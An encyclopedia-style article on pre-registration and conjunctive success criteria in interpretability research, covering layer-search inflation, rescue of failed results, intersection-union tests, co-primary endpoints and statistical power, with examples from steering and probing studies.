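# Pre-registered analysis plans with conjunctive success criteria in interpretability research

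## Interpretability studies, pre-registration and the rescue of failed results

A pre-registered analysis plan is a dated document in which researchers write down, before they see any results, what they will test, how they will test it and which outcome will count as success. A conjunctive success criterion in such a plan is met only if all of its listed conditions hold. Medicine and psychology have used pre-registration for years, but it is recent in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Most of the examples are preprints from 2026, several by single authors or small groups, and not known to have passed peer review. Their plans address a weakness of the field. An interpretability study can measure so much, so easily, that a team whose main test fails can usually find another result that came out well and report that instead.

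### What interpretability studies measure

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. One can picture this list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a "direction" as an arrow in that space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding these computations well enough to predict what a network will do, or to serve another practical purpose such as controlling it. Some researchers start from the parts of a network and ask what each part does, while others start from a human concept, such as falsehood or flattery, and look for the parts that correspond to it.

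A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations at one layer to predict a property of the text, such as whether a user's statement is false. If it predicts well on examples outside its training set, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Even a high score needs a comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe for the response modes of a 70-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never written those responses, reached 0.72 because the response mode was partly predictable from the prompts alone.

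Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and label each one based on the texts that activate it, so they typically claim that a particular feature represents a particular concept.

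A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a running model's activations. If *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *v* the direction (scaled to length one) and *α* a number that sets the strength, the model continues from *h* + *αv* instead of *h*. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a sycophancy vector, where sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. It takes 100 questions in which a user states a false belief, pairs each with an answer that endorses the belief and an answer that corrects it, and derives the vector from the average activations on the two sets of answers. A successful steering experiment supports the causal claim that moving the activations along this direction changes the model's behavior.

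Activation patching is also a causal method. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the activations at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first run's output. If it does, that site carries information that the output depends on, at least for inputs of this kind.

Success with one of these methods is weak evidence about the others. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), a single-author preprint on networks that model fluid flow rather than language, reports a direction that predicted one property of the flow with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the network along it barely changed the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models that write a wrong plus or minus sign mid-calculation. Subtracting a single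 direction corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B. The same intervention corrected almost none in Phi-4, although the evidence about which layers write the sign was just as good. A team whose steering test fails may therefore still have an excellent probe score, but it changes the claim if it reports that score instead.

### Exploration, confirmation and the history of registration

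*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines pre-registration as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. The purpose is to separate exploratory work, in which researchers look through data to find patterns and form hypotheses, from confirmatory work, in which they state a hypothesis first and then test it on data other than those that suggested it. Both are necessary, but researchers easily confuse them and sometimes publish exploratory findings as confirmed predictions. In the paper's example, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit in one, and decides afterwards that this one was the most relevant. Readers can't interpret a p-value below 0.05 in such a case unless they know whether it came from one test or from 20, 200 or 2,000.

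The problem extends to research on computational methods. In *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of methods are essentially exploratory, including some that look confirmatory. They add that a single study can contain both kinds of work. Agarwal and colleagues' study contains both. They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose their layers, direction and pass marks, recorded those choices in a version-control system, and only then scored 2,253 new cases. They report that 23 of the 29 registered checks passed, and they include the six that failed.

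Researchers also have to state in the plan how much each analysis counts. The primary test, which may be a fixed set of tests, alone decides whether the study's claim is supported. A secondary result comes from an analysis that the researchers also planned in advance, often with its own pass rule, but it does not affect the verdict. A descriptive result is a quantity they report without a pass rule. Modgil labels every confirmatory finding in this way. One of the three studies had two primary hypotheses and two secondary ones. Both secondary hypotheses passed, but one of the primary ones failed, and the verdict remained "partially supported".

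Pre-registration developed first in clinical medicine. According to the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a 1997 United States law first required trials under the Food and Drug Administration to be registered, the general registry ClinicalTrials.gov followed in 2000, and reputable medical journals now refuse unregistered trials. A registered protocol normally names a primary outcome, so that investigators cannot measure many outcomes and pick the best. This has only partly worked. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 76 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals and found high rates of outcome switching, although all five journals endorsed reporting standards that forbid it.

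Psychologists took up registration after evidence that much of their literature rested on flexible analysis and on hypotheses that researchers had invented after seeing the results. In 2013 Chris Chambers, an editor at the journal *Cortex*, introduced a stricter form, the Registered Report, in which peer review comes before data collection. The template *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* describes two stages. At Stage 1 reviewers see only the introduction, the methods and any pilot data, and they ask whether the plan includes quality checks and positive controls (cases with a known effect, which show that the test can detect one). If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. At Stage 2 reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, and unplanned analyses go into a separate section.

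Machine learning researchers have tried the stricter form of pre-registration. After a small trial in computer vision, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for which authors submitted an experimental protocol and no results (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). They complained that the field rewards positive results and higher benchmark scores, so groups leave out negative findings and others unknowingly repeat them. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues ran a second edition in December 2021 (*The pre-registration workshop*). *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that what these workshops called pre-registration is what other fields call a Registered Report. Plain pre-registration needs only a third party to time-stamp the plan, not reviewers. Modgil's preprint follows this lighter form, with a public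 record of commits instead of prior review. Even the lighter form was uncommon until recently; *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) observed that language processing researchers rarely used it.

### Rescue

A rescue is the use of a secondary, descriptive or newly chosen result to support a claim whose primary test failed. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) uses the word this way, although it studies how language models turn written theories into programs and does not examine model internals. Its registered plan stated that if the conjunctive criterion failed, no secondary result could serve as a "partial or consolation finding", and the remaining analyses would describe a null result and be "not a rescue of it". The criterion failed, and the paper presents its secondary analyses as descriptions of a null result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small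 transformer models, has a similar rule against quietly restating a claim in a weaker form after it misses its numerical threshold.

Researchers can rescue a failed result in good faith. Nosek and colleagues describe how researchers misremember a study's original purpose once they know how it came out, and sincerely believe they would have predicted the result. Continuing to work after a failure is also not a rescue in itself. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether a probe could use a model's activations to recover the path the model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. On the sealed test data the probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the observed choice. Sion reports that the criterion was not met and presents two further experiments as exploratory. The first exposed a flaw in the design, since anyone who can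 identify the chosen option can sometimes work out the unchosen one by elimination, but this did not change the verdict on the original test.

Failed results are easier to rescue in interpretability than in most fields. A team that studies an open model can rerun its experiment on the same weights the same afternoon, whereas a clinical team has to recruit more patients. Modgil's three studies together took about 70 logged hours on one consumer graphics card. Public models also resemble the existing datasets that psychologists reanalyse. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* describes the danger that researchers will explore such data first, then write hypotheses to match without making the order clear.

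In sycophancy research, the analysis choices multiply quickly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes four types of sycophancy and tests its steering direction at each layer and at six strengths, which makes 192 settings in a 32-layer model. It steers at every token position, whereas *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* steers only at the last position, across three neighbouring layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three ways of building the vector. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares three kinds of site within a layer. It measures the share of initially correct answers that the model gets wrong after the user objects, whereas *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures a shift in log-odds. All of these choices are defensible, and sweeping through them is a good way to explore. The problem is that a team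 can also make them after its main test has failed.

Researchers can also easily justify almost any choice of layer after the fact. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scored probes at ten layers in each of three models and found that scores varied little from about three-eighths of the depth upward. A good probe score at layer 19 of a 32-layer model is therefore weak grounds for preferring that layer to its neighbours.

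*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, is the largest measurement of this freedom, though it covers only one small model (GPT-2 small) and one task. It varied seven kinds of analytic choice involved in finding a circuit, the subset of a model's connections that produces a behaviour. Every option came from published software, and together they gave 18,480 combinations. One search method would not run, and many other combinations yielded no circuit, which left 7,561 that supported some claim. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of these, was that early layers produce the behaviour. The next, supported by 28.5%, was that late layers do. An analyst could therefore have reached either conclusion with settings that a reviewer would accept, though how far this holds for larger models is unknown.

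### An invented example

In an invented example, a team claims that a particular direction at layer 14 of a 32-layer language model makes the model agree more often with users' false statements. The team builds the direction from one set of prompts and holds back 400 others, each containing one false statement. It runs the model on the 400 prompts twice, once unaltered and once with the direction added at layer 14, and counts how often the model agrees. The plan requires a rise of at least 10 percentage points, so if the unaltered model agrees on 120 prompts (30%), the steered model has to agree on at least 160 (40%). A claim of this kind could realistically fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result on a closely related claim.

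Suppose the steered model agrees on 132 prompts, a rise of 3 points, and the test fails. The team spends an afternoon rerunning the experiment at each of the other 31 layers and finds that at layer 19 the model agrees on 168 prompts, a rise of 12 points. It then publishes a paper titled "A sycophancy direction at layer 19". In the introduction, the team explains that abstract concepts tend to form past the middle of a network. In the methods section, it writes that it "selected the layer with the strongest effect", and it presents a probe's high accuracy at layer 19 as independent support. Layer 14 appears only as one point on a curve in the appendix. Everything in the paper could be true, but the team used the same 400 prompts to pick layer 19 out of 32 candidates and to measure the effect there, and readers have no way to learn that it had planned to test layer 14 and got a negative result.

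## Fixing the primary test and the confirmatory layer

A published plan would have prevented the team in the invented example from swapping layer 14 for layer 19 without readers noticing. The team could still have kept layer 14 but steered at every token instead of the last one, rebuilt the direction from different prompts, or dropped the prompts on which the model gave a vague answer. A primary test is fixed when a stranger could run it from the written plan and reach the same verdict as the team. For a steering or probing study, fixing the test takes about ten decisions.

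### What the plan has to fix

The table fills in these decisions for the invented example.

| Decision | What the team could write | What stays open if it leaves this out |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | The exact checkpoint, identified by its version hash | Rerunning on a later release or a sibling model |
| Layer | Layer 14, at the output of the whole layer | 31 other layers, and several sites within each |
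| Token position | The last token of the prompt | All tokens, an average, the first token of the answer |
| Direction | Difference of average activations over 100 named prompt pairs, scaled to length one, added at one stated strength | Other prompts, other formulas, other strengths |
| Metric | Share of answers that agree with the false statement, judged by one grader with fixed instructions | Log-odds, a graded score, another grader |
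| Comparison | The same 400 prompts without steering | A weaker baseline |
| Exclusions | None; a vague answer counts as not agreeing | Dropping inconvenient prompts |
| Threshold | A rise of at least 10 percentage points | Calling a rise of 3 points a success |
| Interval method | 95% interval from 10,000 resamples of whole prompts | Whichever method gives the narrowest interval |
| Random seeds | Listed for text generation and for resampling | Rerunning until a lucky draw |

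Some published plans are about this detailed. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which does not examine model internals, froze its statistics, predicted directions, thresholds, samples and exclusion rules in a configuration file before generating any data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies automatic scores for explanations of neurons. Its plan for extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400 did not allow exclusions, a later choice of scoring rubric or changes to how the results were pooled.

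It is hard to know in advance which of the ten will matter, but the layer often does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), moving one probe from layer 5 to layer 36 of Llama 3.3 70B raised its score on one evaluation from 0.505 to 0.956 and lowered it on another from 0.292 to 0.000. Token position can matter as much or hardly at all. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that three positions around the end of the user's turn gave nearly the same result. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), by contrast, a probe could read a copied digit only at that digit's own token. That study's registered test used the last token of the prompt and could not be scored, because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

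A plan also has to specify the token position both for building the direction and for using it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* built directions from the last token and compared ways of scoring a text with them. In every case, taking the maximum score across all tokens did worse than scoring the last token. That result applies to directions fitted at the last token, and directions fitted across all tokens might have done better.

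Some ways of constructing a direction leave researchers fewer choices. In the study of sign errors described in the previous section, Agarwal and colleagues computed their direction from the model's weights. They subtracted the output matrix's row for the plus token from its row for the minus token, multiplied the difference by the final normalisation weights and scaled the result to length one. Because this method uses no prompts, nobody can change the direction later by choosing different ones.

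Exclusions set the denominator of a success rate, so they can determine whether a test passes. When Agarwal and colleagues steered Mistral-Small on held-out determinant problems, they flipped 46 of 80 errors (57.5%) among cases where, before the intervention, the model had favoured the sign it wrote. Among all errors in which the model had written a minus, the same run flipped 39 of 114 (34%). Their plan specified the first denominator and a pass mark of 20%, which both rates exceed. With a pass mark of 50%, only the first rate would have passed.

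A threshold is useful only if the team doesn't count a near miss as a success. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* registered a minimum accuracy gain of 8.25 points on a set of mathematics problems, measured a gain of 6.4 and reported the outcome as unclear. Under a rule in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), when a clear trend misses its registered threshold, the report gives both the failed test and the size of the trend.

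The choice of random seed matters most when effects are small. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For one model and data set, the benefit of pretraining was −0.060 with one seed but averaged +0.059 over five, so a team free to choose its seed could have reported that pretraining helped or that it hurt.

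### The arithmetic of searching layers

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still succeeds one time in 20. If researchers run this test on each of a model's 32 layers, 1.6 layers will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer passes is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Other open choices multiply the number of tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considered three kinds of probe and three ways of combining tokens, which would make 288 combinations in a 32-layer model.

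Layers are not independent, however. Each layer in a language model adds its output to a running sum that it passes on, so the activations at layer 15 are mostly those at layer 14 plus a small change. If a chance pattern in the prompts produces a false success at layer 14, it will often produce one at layer 15 too. If all 32 layers gave the same answer, the chance of a false success would fall to 5%. It would be 14% if they behaved like 3 independent tests, and 34% if they behaved like 8. The true figure depends on the model, the data and the metric, and a team that reports its best layer at the ordinary 5% level does not know which figure applies.

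*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, published at ICML) examines how this affects claims that two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that when the representations are unrelated, the expected maximum is at most *μ* + *Cσ*√(log *M*), where *μ* is the average similarity by chance, *σ* measures its spread, *C* is a constant and *M* is the number of layer pairs. The bound grows slowly with *M* and does not require the pairs to be independent. In simulations with pure noise, the highest similarity was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2. The researchers write that correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons, but that in typical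 use this does not offset the inflation from a larger search.

The amount by which the search inflates a score varies widely. Jeon and colleagues compared picking the layer to probe by its score on the test data with picking it by its score on separate validation data. Picking on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also made a middle layer appear better than the output layer, an advantage that disappeared when they picked on validation data. In one of those, the middle layer scored 0.006 higher than the output layer under the first method and 0.139 lower under the second. One of the data sets had only four people in its test set, which makes it easy to select a layer on noise, and Jeon and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) made the same comparison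 for language models with twelve candidate layers and found that accuracy was inflated by only 0.001 to 0.019. An error of that size is harmless for a probe that scores far above chance, but it matters when the claimed effect is only one or two percentage points.

### Choosing the layer and testing it once

The simplest remedy is to search on one set of data and test on another. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) did this to test whether probes could recover facts such as a place's location from a model's activations. It fitted probes on 80% of the training data, picked the layer with the best average score on the other 20%, refitted the probe on all the training data and scored it once on the test data. For the model Pythia-2.8B, this procedure selected layer 24 for places and layer 28 for historical figures.

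The discovery data must also exclude whatever the test holds out. One test in the same study held out whole continents and historical periods, but the training data contained examples from all of them, so choosing a layer on that data would have let the held-out groups influence the choice. The study instead fixed layer 19, at 60% of the model's depth, in advance for this test. A fixed depth is a reasonable fallback. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that probing a single normalisation step at 60% depth in several families of language models beat probing the final layer's output, the usual choice, on 21 of 24 tasks. However, a fixed rule can miss the best layer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and bias type.

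The selection rule can itself choose poor layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used a general validation procedure, which picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes. The probes at those layers were close to useless on most of the actual evaluations, so the study switched both to a different rule and reported the early layers as controls. A team can avoid some of this by limiting the candidate layers in advance and by selecting on the same quantity that it will test. In the invented example, the team would choose the layer by its steering effect rather than by a probe score, because directions that probe well often fail to steer.

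The plan also needs a rule for ties and near-ties. Jeon and colleagues ran the same analysis of one model twice and measured a pretraining benefit of 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because two stages of the network had nearly equal validation scores and each run picked a different one. A rule for exact ties would not have helped, so the rule should set a margin. Suppose the team tries every layer on 200 discovery prompts and sees a rise of 15 points at layer 16, 14 points at layer 14 and less than 12 everywhere else. If the plan says to take the earliest layer within 2 points of the best, anyone who runs the analysis will choose layer 14 as the confirmatory layer.

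The team then runs the test once, on prompts it has not used before. Running it again on the same prompts after seeing the first result would turn them into discovery data. In two of the three fluid-flow studies, Modgil enforced this with software that loaded the test set only for the frozen evaluation script, and only if the committed registration was unchanged. In the third, only the written protocol prohibited a second look. Modgil first tried the final configuration there on training and validation data, a sensible way to find bugs without opening the test set. Sion sealed the activations for 4,800 test cases separately from the correct answers, then scored them in a single 30-second run.

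A surprising result from the discovery stage can still be tested fairly, but the test needs new data. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which studies how code models repair their own programs rather than the models' internals, found two large unplanned effects after an earlier set of registered tests gave mixed results. Its rule allowed one new registered test for each effect and excluded the discovery results from the new analysis. The invented team would need to register layer 19 and write another 400 prompts.

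### Correcting for the search instead

A team with too little data to split can test every layer and make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers has to reach a p-value below 0.0016. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5% however the layers are correlated, and it lets the team name the layers that passed. It also makes each test less sensitive. If a single uncorrected test had an 80% chance of detecting the effect at layer 14, the corrected test would have about a 36% chance, and the team would need roughly twice as many prompts to get back to 80%. Holm's method, which *Contagious Fingerprints* applied across nine tests, relaxes the level after each success, but the first success is just as hard to get because the smallest p-value still has to meet the full Bonferroni standard.

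Gröger and colleagues prefer to test the maximum directly. To apply their procedure to probes, researchers compute the score at every layer and keep the highest. They then shuffle the labels across the texts, recompute the score at every layer using that same shuffle, and again keep the highest. After *K* shuffles, they count the number, *b*, whose maximum equalled or exceeded the real one. The p-value is (1 + *b*)/(*K* + 1). If 3 of 200 shuffles reach the real maximum, the p-value is 4/201, or about 0.02.

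The shuffle has to be the same at every layer. This preserves the correlation between layers, so the test adjusts for the number of effectively independent comparisons without a separate estimate of that number, and it is usually less strict than Bonferroni. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum does not work. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, scores corrected this way still rose with depth. Shuffling also assumes that the examples are interchangeable when there is no effect, so if several prompts are variations on one question, the team has to shuffle them in groups. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the procedure, and *From Plato to Aristotle* registered the maximum over layers alongside two fixed depths, the middle and the last layer.

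These methods support different claims. A significant maximum shows that the effect exists at some layer, but the highest score still overestimates its size. A single confirmatory layer gives an unbiased estimate at full sensitivity, provided the right layer was chosen from the discovery data. If the claim is about a particular layer, as in the invented example, choosing it first is the better method. If the claim is only that the network contains the information somewhere, testing the maximum wastes less data and removes the risk of choosing the wrong layer.

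### Chachamovits's two studies

*Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, September 2026) reports two null results, one from a test fixed in advance and one from a test that was not. Its sole author, the founder of a company that develops AI governance systems, declares a possible commercial interest. The tests examined whether phase features, which are computed from a model's activations, help predict when the model will give a wrong answer. These features track how the activations rotate relative to a starting point across nineteen positions in the prompt, before the model begins its answer. Each prompt contained an official register giving a project's status, such as VOID, and zero, two, four or six copies of an unverified note claiming a different status.

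The first study left few analysis choices open. Chachamovits fixed the model revision and layer for each test. The main test used layer 35 of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the replication used layer 24 of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The written rules excluded cases in which the answer did not clearly name a status, which removed 16 of 1,152 cases for the main model and 89 for the other. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong-answer case a higher score than a randomly chosen right-answer case, where 0.5 is guessing. Chachamovits compared the results with a strong baseline that already used the prompt's properties, the model's uncertainty, an ordinary probe and other geometric features. To calculate the interval, Chachamovits drew 10,000 resamples with a recorded seed, keeping each group of four prompts together because the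 four versions of each prompt are not independent.

Success required that the phase features raise AUROC by at least 0.05, that the 99% interval around the gain exclude zero, and that the gain in the replication model have the same sign. AUROC rose from 0.79932 to 0.80018, a gain of 0.00087, with an interval from −0.0046 to +0.0069. Even the top of that interval is far below 0.05. The replication gain was 0.00019, so only the third condition held. It was the weakest of the three, because two small differences will share a sign about half the time even when there is no effect.

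The second study used the larger model and asked whether phase features predict that the answer will change when the note appears more often. Chachamovits tried fifteen versions, one for each layer from 24 to 36 and two that combined all thirteen layers. Fourteen lowered the AUROC slightly. Layer 25 raised it by 0.00027, from 0.70305 to 0.70332, with a gain in three of five blocks of data. The rule required a gain in at least four blocks, so no version advanced. Chachamovits states that the findings "do not justify promoting layer 25", though an author looking for a positive result could have written about it. Layer 25's gain is smaller than the smallest inflation that *Character Information in Language Models* measured from picking the best layer, although that study used accuracy instead of AUROC. Layer 35, fixed for the first study, ranked last of the fifteen, which suggests that the ranking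 at this scale is mostly noise.

Chachamovits also admits that nobody can show the rule for the second study was written before the results were known. The signed protocol of 11 August proposed selecting a version on one further block of data and evaluating it once on another, although the first study had already opened both. In the run of 9 September, Chachamovits instead applied a three-part rule to the five blocks already used for development. By then, earlier output had shown gains of only thousandths, and Chachamovits found no dated amendment explaining the change. The new rule also dropped some of the protocol's safeguards, such as a limit on losses at particular prompt lengths. Since nothing passed, the new rule did not produce a false success. But because the result comes from fifteen attempts on reused data, it would have been weak evidence even if layer 25 had won in a fourth block.

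### The scorecard for sign errors

Agarwal and colleagues fixed their layers in advance for five models, and the results show how often a choice made on discovery data holds up. They wrote a separate plan for each model and froze it, together with the held-out cases, between 31 August and 15 September 2026. Each plan contained six predictions with numerical pass marks. For most models these were, roughly:

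- the network settles on the wrong sign in its late layers;
- the named layers push towards the sign that the model wrote;
- the direction separates cases with a written minus from cases with a written plus;
- removing the direction or the named layers weakens the wrong sign;
- the same signal affects correct answers in a stated way;
- steering flips errors, while a random direction of equal size does nothing.

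For Phi-4 the team predicted the reverse on the interventions, that they would change almost nothing.

| Model | Layers named in the plan | Confirmed | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77, 79 | 6 | none |
| Phi-4 | 37, 39 | 6 | none |
| Mistral-Small | 37, 38, 39 | 5 | 1 near miss |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75, 78 | 5 | 1 clear miss |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55, 58 | 1 | 4 near misses, 1 not scored |

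Qwen's miss resembles the invented example, except that Agarwal and colleagues reported it honestly. They had predicted that the direction would separate minus from plus at layers 75 and 78, but the order was reversed at both. The predicted separation appeared at layer 79, where it held for 77.9% of pairs. They mention layer 79 but still count the result as a miss.

On Gemma, the team chose the wrong layers in advance and missed two thresholds. The plan required the decision to peak at layer 55 or later in at least half of the cases, but the team found 42.9% on determinants and 39.7% on integrals. Removing the chosen set of layers had to weaken the wrong sign by 1.5 units, and it did so by 1.235. In the preregistration appendix, Agarwal and colleagues write that the held-out data later placed the strongest layers at 58 and 60, and that they scored layers 55 and 58 anyway. But elsewhere in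 the paper, they describe 58 and 60 as the layers frozen on discovery data. Gemma's one confirmed prediction rests on 18 flipped errors, the same total given in the steering appendix for an intervention at layers 58 and 60. If the preregistration appendix is correct, the team may have confirmed that prediction at a layer it chose after seeing held-out results.

The total of 23 out of 29 also depends on how one counts. Llama's steering test was not in the team's frozen plan. The team labels it exploratory but includes it as a confirmation; without it, the score is 22 out of 28. For both Phi and Mistral, the prediction about late layers passed on determinants and narrowly failed on integrals. The team counts Phi's as confirmed, under a pooling rule in its plan, and Mistral's as a near miss. Agarwal and colleagues disclose all of this. They give each prediction a verdict but set no pass mark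 for the whole scorecard, so readers have to decide what 23 out of 29 establishes.

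## Conjunctive success criteria and their error rates

Two of Agarwal and colleagues' five models would have passed if all six predictions had to hold, and four would have passed if only four predictions had to. A conjunctive criterion sets the stricter rule, that every prediction must hold, in advance. This keeps false positives rare without correcting for the number of conditions, but each extra condition makes the study more likely to miss a real effect.

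### The intersection-union test

A conjunctive criterion is statistically an intersection-union test. Suppose a claim has *k* parts, and let *θ* be the true values of everything the study measures. For each part *i*, let Θᵢ be the set of values of *θ* for which that part is false. The overall null hypothesis is that at least one part is false, which means *θ* lies in the union Θ₁ ∪ … ∪ Θₖ. The researchers test each part separately at level *α*, usually 5%, and accept the claim only if every test rejects its null hypothesis.

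The Bonferroni correction is unnecessary here, for a reason that takes four steps:

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then at least one of its parts is false. Call it part *j*.
2. The rule accepts the claim only if all *k* tests reject, so test *j* has to reject.
3. The null hypothesis of test *j* is true, so this test rejects with a probability of at most *α*.
4. All *k* tests cannot reject together more often than test *j* rejects alone, so the rule accepts the false claim with a probability of at most *α*.

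The argument holds for any number of tests and does not assume they are independent, so a team can run all of them on the same prompts.

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980, a technical report that became a journal article in 1982) gave this proof for a buyer deciding whether a product is good enough. Its example was upholstery fabric, for which an industry standard listed nine requirements, including a minimum breaking strength, resistance to fading and a flammability test. Some of these are averages, others are pass rates, and several are probably correlated, so a realistic statistical model of all nine together would be very hard to build, but testing each one separately is easy. Interpretability studies are in a similar position when they combine a percentage, a correlation and a classifier score.

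Berger also showed that the rule is not needlessly strict, because the error rate can reach *α* when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. A fabric that fails on everything is easy to reject, but one that is strong and colourfast but slightly too flammable will pass about as often as it would pass the flammability test alone. The result applies to one-sided standards such as "at least 50 pounds", but can fail when a property has to stay between two limits.

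Under some further conditions, the simple rule detects true claims at least as often as any other rule that has the same error rate and never fails a set of results that is at least as good on every measure as one it passes. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a more elaborate intersection-union test that has more power than the standard likelihood ratio test at the same error rate. But under the conditions above, a rule can detect true claims more often than the simple one at the same error rate only by failing some results that are at least as good on every measure as results it passes, which would be hard to defend in an analysis plan.

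### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators have used the same logic for years. The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), uses the term "co-primary endpoints" for a set of outcomes when a drug must show an effect on all of them. A migraine drug, for example, may have to increase both the share of patients who are free of pain after two hours and the share who are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Each endpoint is tested at the full significance level because the trial succeeds only if the drug shows an effect on every one.

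Under the opposite rule, any one success is enough. A burn treatment might count as effective if it either speeds up healing or reduces scarring. As in a search across layers, the chance of a false success then grows with the number of tests. At the 5% level, it is 14% for three independent tests and 40% for ten. The FDA's figures are lower, at 7% for three endpoints and 22% for ten, because it counts only false findings in the drug's favour. Under the conjunctive rule, three independent tests at the 5% level would all succeed by chance once in 8,000 studies.

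Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, argue that when success requires passing every test, the joint false positive rate is so low that the individual tests can be less strict. Two independent tests at the 2.5% level would both succeed by chance in 0.0625% of trials of a useless drug. Raising each test's level to about 15.8% would bring the joint rate to 2.5% and let the trial detect real effects much more often. They acknowledge that the right adjustment depends on how closely the tests are related.

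However, their calculation assumes that both effects are absent. If one effect is strong and the other is absent, which is Berger's worst case, the strong one passes nearly every time and the relaxed rule accepts a false claim in 15.8% of trials. This case is realistic in steering experiments, where a team often knows from its discovery data that adding a direction changes the model's answers, but not whether it changes them more than a random direction would. The FDA rejects any increase in *α* for co-primary endpoints because it requires each effect to be convincing by itself.

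Neither rule applies if the researchers make several separate claims. Parker and Weir (2022), in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses*, note that testing more outcomes does not raise the error rate of any single comparison. A claim about blood pressure at 12 weeks keeps its 5% error rate whatever else the trial measured. The rate rises when the researchers treat that one result as proof that the treatment works in general. Similarly, a team that tests a direction on agreement, flattery and false praise can report each result separately, but it would need a correction to claim "a sycophancy direction" from whichever test succeeded.

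### The cost in power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If three independent tests each have 80% power, all three succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8³). For the whole criterion to have 80% power, each test needs about 93%.

| Number of independent conditions | Joint power if each has 80% | Power each needs for a joint 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
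| 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 98% |
| 27 | 0.2% | 99.2% |

For an ordinary two-sided test, raising power from 80% to 93% takes about 50% more prompts. This is feasible in most interpretability studies, where the extra prompts require computing time and work to write. In medicine, raising power means recruiting more patients, and the FDA advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

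Positive correlation between the tests reduces the loss of power. If the three test statistics follow a normal distribution and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the joint power rises from 51% to about 61%. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 69%. With perfect correlation the three tests succeed or fail together, so the joint power equals the 80% power of a single test. Negative correlation lowers the joint power, which could fall to 40% in the extreme case.

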